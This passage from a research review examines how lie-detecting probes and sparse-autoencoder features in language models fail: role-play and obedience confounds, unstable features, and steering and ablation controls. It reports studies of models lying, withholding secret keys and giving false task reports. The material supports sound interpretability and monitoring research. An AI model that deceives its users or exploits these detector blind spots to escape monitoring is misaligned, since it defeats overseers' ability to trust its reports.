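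The "Did you lie?" probe reads the model's activations on its reply to that question, which is asked after the model's original answer. The DolusChat probe was trained on a large set of prompts, each with a truthful and a dishonest answer. The chat-format fact probe was trained on true and false statements about cities and Spanish words.

The instruction probe's AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 when both answers were placed after the same character prompt. Part of the drop could come from having the model process an answer it would not have written after that prompt. But placing both answers after the assistant prompt has the same drawback, and the probe still reached 0.819 there.

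The "Did you lie?" probe fell to 0.328, which the loss of the prompt as a clue does not fully explain either. A probe that had relied only on the prompt should fall to about 0.5. This one ranked true answers below false ones more often than not, so some other property must have pushed its scores the wrong way. When a model is told to play a flat-earther, the true answer is both unlikely and contrary to its instructions.

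Von Klinski and colleagues made separate tests for likelihood, persona belief and compliance. On the compliance test, seven of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.2 because they nearly always favoured the obedient answer. The DolusChat probe scored lowest, at 0.032. Its training answers either repeat or contradict information in the prompt, so the probe may have learned to treat agreement with the prompt as truth.

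The persona-belief test describes a character named Nora who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows the answer to agree or disagree with her, so neither answer breaks an instruction. The instruction probe scored 0.747 and the role-play probe 0.640, while several others scored close to 1. All three tests use a few fixed templates and very simple questions, mostly arithmetic. They are good at exposing a confound, but they can't measure how large its effect would be in ordinary conversations.

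### A probe trained to ignore obedience

The new probe's training data is similar to that of the chat-format fact probe, but adds examples in which the true answer disobeys the prompt. In some, the prompt tells the model to answer "No" whatever the question, and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The true answer, "Yes", is then very unlikely. Others do the same for questions whose true answer is "No", so truth no longer goes together with obedience or likelihood.

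The probe scored 1.000 on all three confound tests for Llama. Von Klinski and colleagues say this is unsurprising because they designed the training data to separate those properties. The probe's AUROC of 0.976 with the same character prompt is better evidence, since the training data included no flat-earthers or wizards. When they added the new examples to the chat-format fact probe's training data without adding a new topic, its AUROC on the characters rose from 0.885 to 0.975 and its compliance test score from 0.105 to 1.000.

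The choice of token also mattered. The original fact probe read the last token of the statement and scored 0.607 with the same character prompt. Reading the marker that ends the model's turn instead, with the same training texts, raised the score to 0.898. A probe can therefore score poorly because it reads the wrong token, as well as because it learned the wrong property.

The new probe did less well on fictional characters. On Gemma 3, it scored 0.693 for a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books, compared with 0.999 for an astrologer. The researchers suggest that the model may have difficulty separating facts about a richly described fictional world from facts about the real one.

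### When role-play counts as lying

Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. To establish this "default belief", they asked each question five times under the assistant prompt. A model that plays a flat-earther at the user's request is lying by this definition when it says the Earth is flat, even though nobody is deceived.

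The definition was chosen for safety reasons. A user who reads false medical advice may be harmed whether the model was lying, acting or confused. The definition also gives a clear rule for labelling, without having to decide what a character believes. But a detector that meets this definition comes closer to detecting statements that contradict the assistant's beliefs than to detecting deception.

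The two stress tests therefore give opposite labels to very similar texts. Gupta and colleagues label a response honest when a model playing a medieval peasant describes evil spirits, while von Klinski and colleagues label a response a lie when a model playing a medieval physician recommends bleeding a feverish patient. The role-play probe flagged 96% of the peasant's statements, which is a failure on the first test but would be close to a success on the second. A probe could do well on both tests only by distinguishing peasants from physicians. Researchers have to settle the definition of lying before they can use either result to judge a detector.

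The default-belief test also can't show whether a probe tracks what the model believes or only what is generally accepted as true. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded questions that the assistant answered wrongly, so its belief matches the objective truth on every remaining question. Questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong would distinguish between these possibilities.

Removing the known confounds was not always enough. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe had an AUROC of 1.000 with separate prompts and on the likelihood and persona-belief tests, and 0.990 on the compliance test. With the same character prompt, its AUROC fell to 0.171. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign of further, unidentified confounds. One candidate is the character's sincerity. After a flat-earther says that the Earth is round, the model may process "Did you lie?" from the flat-earther's point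 of view and treat the true statement as a lie. Nora's test might miss this because her prompt gives her a single odd belief and leaves the answer open.

### SAE features compared with the original activations

SAE features might make better detectors than probes on the model's original activations, since an SAE is meant to separate properties that are mixed together in those activations. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained the same kinds of classifier on Gemma 2 27B's original activations and on 131,072 SAE features from the same layer. They used 1,000 training examples from DolusChat that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested the classifiers on four different kinds of lie.

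The table shows AUROCs for logistic regression, the simplest classifier. The classifiers in the last two columns were trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half, using activations on a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive.

| Lie in the test set | Original activations | SAE features | Original, trained on same set | SAE, trained on same set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
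| Claiming to be something it believes it is not, such as a human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a question in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The SAE features did about as well as the original activations, and neither did better than chance on three of the four kinds of lie. Moustafa and colleagues did not test the small differences between them for significance. The last two columns show that both the activations and the SAE features contained information that separated lies from truthful responses within each set, but it was difficult to apply a rule learned from one kind of lie to another. A classifier trained within a set can also use that set's confounds, so even a score of 0.92 does not show that the model represents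 deception itself.

The classifiers that did not use the follow-up question scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on Mistral Small 3.1 24B's denials of hazardous knowledge. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents such denials in the opposite way to simple fabrications. The results on compliance point to a simpler explanation. A model that denies knowing how to make a weapon is behaving much as its safety training encourages, so a probe that scores compliance as honesty would rate the denial as truthful.

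The classifiers in this study combined all the SAE features, so the results don't show whether any single feature tracks deception. They do make it a little less likely that the features in *The Secret Agenda* were inactive because SAEs routinely discard information about lying. If SAEs did that, the SAE classifiers should have performed much worse than the classifiers they were compared with. But this study used a different SAE from the one in *The Secret Agenda*, with eight times as many features.

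An earlier, smaller comparison by Templeton and colleagues was more favourable to SAEs. For a few features, they took the examples they had used to find the feature and subtracted the model's average activity on the negative examples from its average activity on the positive ones. They could not interpret the resulting directions from the texts that most activated them. Steering with the directions usually did not have the expected effect, even where steering with the feature had worked. Each direction was made from only a handful of examples, so a probe trained on thousands of texts might do better.

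### Choosing features by their effects

A researcher can look for features that change deception instead of features that are active during it. Lim and colleagues did this for the 112 transcoder features in their study of secret keys. They kept a feature if steering it made the model reveal a key it had withheld, or withhold one it had revealed. They then took the ten that appeared in the most prompts and steered them together.

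Steering the ten features downwards made the model reveal the key in every case where it had previously withheld it. Steering them upwards had much less consistent effects. The model withheld the key in 21% of the cases where it had previously revealed it, but revealed it in 50% of the cases where it had previously withheld it. If the features simply represented deception, increasing them should not have stopped the deception half the time. Lim and colleagues used only one steering strength, five times the feature's original activation, and a change that large may have disrupted the model's behaviour in both directions.

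The controls were 100 groups of ten other features from the same list of 112. Steering each feature on that list had already flipped an answer, so this comparison can't show that deception features have more effect than ordinary ones. It also favours the most common features, because steering changes a feature in proportion to its activation and does nothing when the feature is inactive on a prompt. The control features were inactive more often. Better controls would be features for unrelated topics that are active on the same prompts at similar strength.

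*Rift* (2026) steers with a direction that it does not present as an SAE feature. The direction is the average difference between a model's activations on lies and on honest answers. It separated the two with an AUROC of 0.93, but adding it to Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations produced no specific false answer in eight attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 30%. At moderate strength, the direction made the model say that it wasn't sure.

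*The Agent Knew* (2026) examines false reports by AI agents. The directions that best detected the lies did not reduce them, but a separate honesty direction lowered the share of false reports from 0.67 to 0.45. A random direction of the same strength barely changed the share, from 0.71 to 0.69, which makes the result better controlled than a change in behaviour alone. The honesty direction also preserved fewer of the reports, 80% compared with 96%, and its effect did not carry over when the agents continued their tasks. In both studies, directions that detected lies well did not control them well.

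### Applying the lessons from probes to features

Researchers can apply these test designs directly to SAE features, checking whether a feature still separates true from false answers after the same prompt, or stays inactive when an actor recites a lie. The underlying problem also affects SAE features. Ma and colleagues found that many of their candidate reasoning features responded to inserted words.

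The probe's error rates do not carry over to SAE features, because the SAE did not learn from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' texts. For example, the probe flagged most sarcastic responses, but this is no evidence that a particular SAE feature would flag them too.

It is also unclear whether the remedy would work for SAE features. Adding disobedient true answers to a probe's training data changes the direction the probe learns. An SAE feature's direction is already fixed, so better texts can only help the researcher choose a different feature. If the SAE has no feature that responds to lying and ignores obedience, the researcher won't find one with any set of texts.

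A confounded feature may be harder to notice than a confounded probe. Probes that tracked obedience had AUROCs close to zero on the compliance test, which exposed the confound. A feature that tracked obedience but was active on only a tenth of the obedient answers, and on none of the disobedient ones, would have an AUROC of 0.45 on the same test and would look uninformative. Its firing rates for each combination of truth and obedience would show that it tracked obedience.

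Von Klinski and colleagues have released their role-play dataset, and public SAEs exist for two of the three models in it, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. A practical next test would be to run labelled deception features on the answers that share a character prompt. The results should be separated by character, because a feature for the vocabulary of deceit could respond to the wording of some false answers. The conspiracy theorist, for example, says in one false answer that the government "faked" the Moon landing on a "secret" film set, while the believer in phlogiston can give false answers about why things burn without using such words. A feature that is active for the conspiracy theorist but not for the believer in phlogiston is probably responding to talk of deception. One that is active on both characters' false answers and inactive on their true ones would be a much better candidate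 for tracking falsehood.

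## Evidence from other methods and from interventions

Suppose a feature is active on every character's false answers in the role-play set and inactive on their true ones, and that it passes the same test on new texts. The feature could then reasonably be said to track falsehood in texts like these. But it might exist only in this SAE, because another SAE trained on the same model could divide the activations differently. The language model also might not use the feature when it generates text. Testing more texts cannot settle either point, so the evidence has to come from other measures, other SAEs and experiments that change the feature.

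### Two traits measured in three ways

Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Suppose a researcher has 400 texts in which lies are about as likely as honest statements to be negative in tone. The researcher scores each text for deception using an SAE feature, a probe and human raters who know the facts, and for negative sentiment using a second feature, a second probe and the same raters. The correlations below are invented.

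| | Deception: feature | Deception: probe | Deception: raters | Sentiment: feature | Sentiment: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception: probe | 0.60 | | | | |
| Deception: raters | 0.64 | 0.68 | | | |
| Sentiment: feature | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 | | |
| Sentiment: probe | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.68 | |
| Sentiment: raters | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Measures of the same trait correlate at 0.60 or more (convergent evidence), while measures of different traits correlate at 0.20 or less (discriminant evidence). The highest different-trait correlations (0.18, 0.19 and 0.20) are between measures that share a method, so the method itself has a small effect. The table easily meets Campbell and Fiske's criteria, which require same-trait correlations to exceed different-trait correlations, whether or not the different-trait measures share a method. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine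 Manufacturing Processes* (2025) restates these criteria for tests of workplace ergonomics.

Now suppose that only the deception feature's own correlations change:

| Deception feature correlated with | Supports the label | Undermines the label |
|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Deception raters | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment feature | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Sentiment probe | 0.10 | 0.61 |
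| Sentiment raters | 0.10 | 0.61 |

With the values in the last column, the feature is mainly a measure of negative tone, whatever its label.

Agreement between methods can also be misleading. Suppose the researcher chose the feature and trained the probe on the same earlier texts, in which 90% of the lies were negative and 90% of the honest statements were not. Both might then track tone. On the 400 balanced texts they could still correlate at 0.59, almost as highly as in the first table, while correlating with the raters' deception scores at only 0.22 and 0.27. Those low correlations would reveal the mistake, but not if the researcher calculated the matrix on the earlier texts. Deception and tone correlate at 0.80 in those texts, so even a perfect measure of tone would look like a good measure of deception. The feature and the probe are also not fully independent, since both use the same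 model's activations.

The correlations in a real matrix can depend heavily on the sample. *EviDial* (2026) covers nine depression symptoms and five protocols for assessing them. Scores for the same symptom under different protocols correlated at 0.738 on average, and scores for different symptoms under the same protocol at 0.309. The same-symptom correlation was 0.84 in the Chinese-language data and 0.55 in the English-language data, while the different-symptom correlation was 0.51 in Chinese and 0.05 in English. Language was confounded with the data source and the instrument, and *EviDial* does not treat the correlations as independent confirmation of construct validity.

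### Whether another SAE would have the feature

SAE training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data can produce different features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a measure of how far two runs agree. They pair each feature direction aᵢ in one SAE with one direction bᵢ in the other, choosing the pairing that makes this average as large as possible:

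PW-MCC = (|cos(a₁, b₁)| + |cos(a₂, b₂)| + … + |cos(aₙ, bₙ)|) / n

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The name stands for pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient.

For SAEs that keep only the K largest values, average consistency was about 0.80 on the small model Pythia-160M. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so other SAEs may do worse, and they cite earlier work in which as few as 30% of features recurred. Rare features were also less consistent. The 33 most frequently active features had a mean cosine of 0.964 with their partners, compared with 0.514 for the 127 rarest, so a feature for one uncommon kind of lie could easily be unstable.

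Features that matched closely also tended to get similar labels. A language model rated the similarity of the labels from 1 to 10 for 20 pairs in each band of cosine similarity. The mean rating was 8.28 for the closest pairs and 1.71 for the most distant.

Consistency across runs is weak evidence for any particular label, since a feature for the topic of fraud could recur in every run. A feature that doesn't recur may still be real. In an experiment with artificial data, Song and colleagues gave an SAE twice as many features as there were true directions. Its features matched the true directions with a score of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because several learned features could represent the same true one. One check is to find the feature's closest match in a second SAE and run the same deception texts through it. If that match has a similar direction but fails the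 test, the first result may depend on details of one encoder.

### SAEs that are partly random

An SAE would appear to succeed to some extent even if it had learned very little. Korznikov and colleagues built three kinds of baseline SAE that did nearly as well as trained ones on interpretability. The first had fixed, random feature directions. The second had a fixed, random encoder, so training could adjust only each feature's threshold and direction. In the third, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

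The third version came closest, but it is only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has 36% of its squared length that training can point elsewhere, and the encoder can learn without restriction. The fully frozen versions did worse on several measures. They explained 58% and 60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a trained SAE, and only about 30% of the features with a random encoder had interpretability scores above 0.7.

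For a test that uses texts, the random encoder is the most relevant baseline, because the encoder determines when a feature fires. One of Korznikov and colleagues' measures is very similar to a category test. It picks the single feature whose mean activation differs most between two groups of texts and uses that feature to classify new texts. The trained SAE reached an accuracy of 0.70 and the SAE with a random encoder reached 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will separate almost any two groups fairly well.

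A researcher could repeat the search for a deception feature in an SAE with a random encoder. If the best feature in that SAE separates lies from honest texts as well as the original feature did, the original result is not evidence that training found a deception feature. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one processor, so the check is practical for small models. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs don't work.

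### One label on many features

Even an accurate label may not distinguish a feature from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed the labels human experts had written for 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features.

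The usual scoring method cannot detect when two features share a label that fails to distinguish them, because it measures only how well a label predicts when its own feature fires. Suppose one feature fires on news reports of fraud and another on spies' cover stories, and both are labeled "deception". A judge given that label could usually tell the texts that activate either feature from random texts about gardening or football, so both labels would score highly.

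McCann suggests testing a label on texts that activate its feature but not a similar feature, and on texts that do the reverse. A judge reads the label and rates how likely the feature is to fire on each text. In his example, the label "deception" would score about 0.5, or chance, while "reports of financial fraud" should score close to 1. He has not yet tried the method on machine-written labels.

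The 82.1% figure comes from a single collection with many features for grammatical number, so it may not apply to deception. Repeated labels are also not always a fault. Many belong to features in different layers, and a model may need information about plurals at several stages. A label as broad as "plural nouns" can be correct for all 101 features. But the repetition does mean that "the deception feature" may be one of many, and that testing one reveals little about the others.

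### Removing a feature or adding more of it

To find out whether the model uses a feature, researchers change it and watch the output. In ablation they remove the feature's contribution from the activation h, and in steering they add some amount c of its direction:

ablation: h′ = h − fᵢ(h)dᵢ
steering: h′ = h + c dᵢ

If ablating a "deception" feature makes a model tell the truth when it would otherwise have lied, the feature has some influence on lying, though that conclusion depends on several controls.

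Steering a model in a random direction can have a surprisingly large effect. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a direction meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' false beliefs. This direction was not an SAE feature. It was compared with 320 random directions, each scaled to change the model's predictions on neutral prompts by the same amount. The random directions had 26.5% of the intended direction's effect on average, though none had as large an effect. Directions only partly aligned with the intended one (cosine about 0.3) had 73% of its effect. Beating random directions therefore shows that the direction matters, but many related directions might work almost as well. A researcher testing an SAE feature should also steer with other features that are active on the same tokens, such as one for the topic, and compare the effects.

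Comparing interventions at equal strength requires choosing which measure of strength to match. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, altered a group of SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B to make it switch between "is" and "are". They calculated the feature values in two ways, with the SAE's encoder and with a least-squares fit, and scaled the second intervention to match the first. The encoder version changed the model's answer in 175 of 304 cases. When they matched the size of the change to the activations, the least-squares version failed to change the answer in 11 of those 175 cases and changed it in one other case. When they matched the size of the change in the model's predictions, the two versions agreed in every case.

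On 24 sentences about gender agreement, matching the size of the change at each token gave closer results than matching the predictions. Matching the predictions also uses the outputs that the experiment is meant to evaluate. Luo and colleagues avoided this by setting the strength on neutral prompts. Zhang and colleagues add that agreement with the encoder version does not make either version a faithful account of the model. For a deception feature, a result that appears under only one kind of matching needs more investigation.

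The model's other abilities need checking too, because a change that stops a model from lying by ruining its sentences is little evidence about deception. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that the usual tests for broken text can miss this damage. In one steering experiment, the tests flagged none of the 96 outputs, but only 12 were free of repeated phrases and had reasonably varied vocabulary.

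### What a successful intervention leaves open

Steering can make a model seem to lie more just by making certain words more likely. Near the end of the model, adding c dᵢ to the activation raises or lowers the score of each possible next word by a roughly fixed amount. Suppose steering with a feature raises the score of "No" by 2 relative to "Yes". This multiplies the odds of "No" by e², or about 7.4, so a probability of 20% becomes 65%. If "No" is the false answer to every test question, the model will seem to lie more than three times as often. Adding an equal number of questions whose true answer is "No" would reveal the problem.

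Luo and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in their own results. Steering made two models, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, favour the correct answer more when a user was wrong, but in three of four comparisons it also made them favour the correct answer less when the user was right. The direction may have made the models more likely to contradict users rather than more accurate. An experiment on deception needs a similar control, such as honest answers that the intervention should not change.

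A feature's apparent meaning can also depend on how strongly it is steered. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered a feature of Qwen3-1.7B whose strongest examples were disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about itself contained a disclaimer. Strong steering in either direction almost eliminated the disclaimers. At a moderate positive setting, the model often wrote about contemplation and introspection instead, though much of that text was repetitive. A feature of Gemma 2 2B gave clearer evidence, because at one setting the model began to speak as "we" while its text remained about as varied as usual. The original labels described when the features fired but didn't cover all the effects of steering them.

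### What a failed intervention leaves open

A feature can detect deception without causing it, so the steering failures in *The Secret Agenda* do not show that the labels were wrong. A model might use a feature to recognise fraud in an email and warn the user, and ablating that feature would not stop the model from lying elsewhere. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that statistical association with a behaviour is not the best basis for choosing features to steer it.

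Other features may also compensate for the loss of one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features linked to philosophy and self-description in Qwen3-1.7B. Suppressing any one of them at a moderate strength left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. When they suppressed all three at that strength, 7 of 72 outputs had meaningless codes in place of content, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations about as much. Suppressing five other groups of three features produced no such codes in 360 outputs, so suppressing three features at once does not by itself explain the result. If several features contribute to lying, removing them one at a time could make each look unimportant.

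A feature's effect may also depend on the context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same features of Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next words changed. Few features pushed the output in one consistent direction. Effects varied most for features linked to operations such as copying, where the right output depends on what the model has to copy. Features linked to facts had more regular effects, though usually in several directions.

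Like copying, lying may involve different words in different contexts. A feature that helped a model lie might raise the probability of "snail" in a game and "no" in a conversation about a hidden key, depending on what the model was lying about. An experiment that looked for a single word promoted in every context would find little, even if the feature were important. Counting the model's lies across varied situations would be a better measure.

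### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, estimate a feature's role without running any text through the model. They compare the feature's encoder weights with the model's input tokens to see which tokens should activate it. They compare its direction dᵢ with the model's output weights to see which tokens it promotes, and with the weights of the next attention layer to see whether it affects which earlier tokens the model attends to.

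Liu and Deng call a feature "semantic" if its ten leading tokens are similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and its influence is concentrated on few tokens. Using the output weights, they classified 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B as semantic. These shares depend on cut-offs they set at the median of one layer, so they are not a count of the features that have a meaning. The spelling rule would also count against a feature that promotes "falsely", "fictitious" and "omission", although those words are related.

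Ablation supported the predictions. Liu and Deng removed 100 semantic features per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on the text that activated it most. They compared each with a non-semantic feature that fired at the same token and had a direction of equal length. Removing the semantic feature had the larger effect on its leading token in 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the layer. They confirmed the predictions about attention similarly.

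This approach uses no texts, so it avoids the confounds that a researcher's texts can introduce. But like Neuronpedia's lists of promoted tokens, it is better suited to the vocabulary of deceit than to lies told in ordinary words. A feature that works through attention could be very important without having an interpretable word list.

### The case for putting effects first

Liu and Deng regard labels based on activating texts as correlational, because such labels don't show what changes when a feature is switched off. On this view, what a feature does matters more than how well its label fits. If ablating a feature reliably stopped a model from deceiving its users and had no harmful side effects, an engineer could use that ablation without knowing whether "deception", "secrecy" or "role-play" was the best name for the feature. Researchers disagree about how often SAEs can provide such control.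 Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite a benchmark in which simple methods steered models better than SAEs did, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform those methods.

The argument is strong when the aim is to change behaviour and the engineer can test the situations that matter. It is weaker for monitoring, because someone who uses a feature as an alarm needs to know when it fires, even if the feature has no effect on the output. "Reliably stops deception" is also a claim about a construct, so to support it the researcher would have to define deception, separate it from secrecy and vary the topic, just as in a test of the feature's activations.
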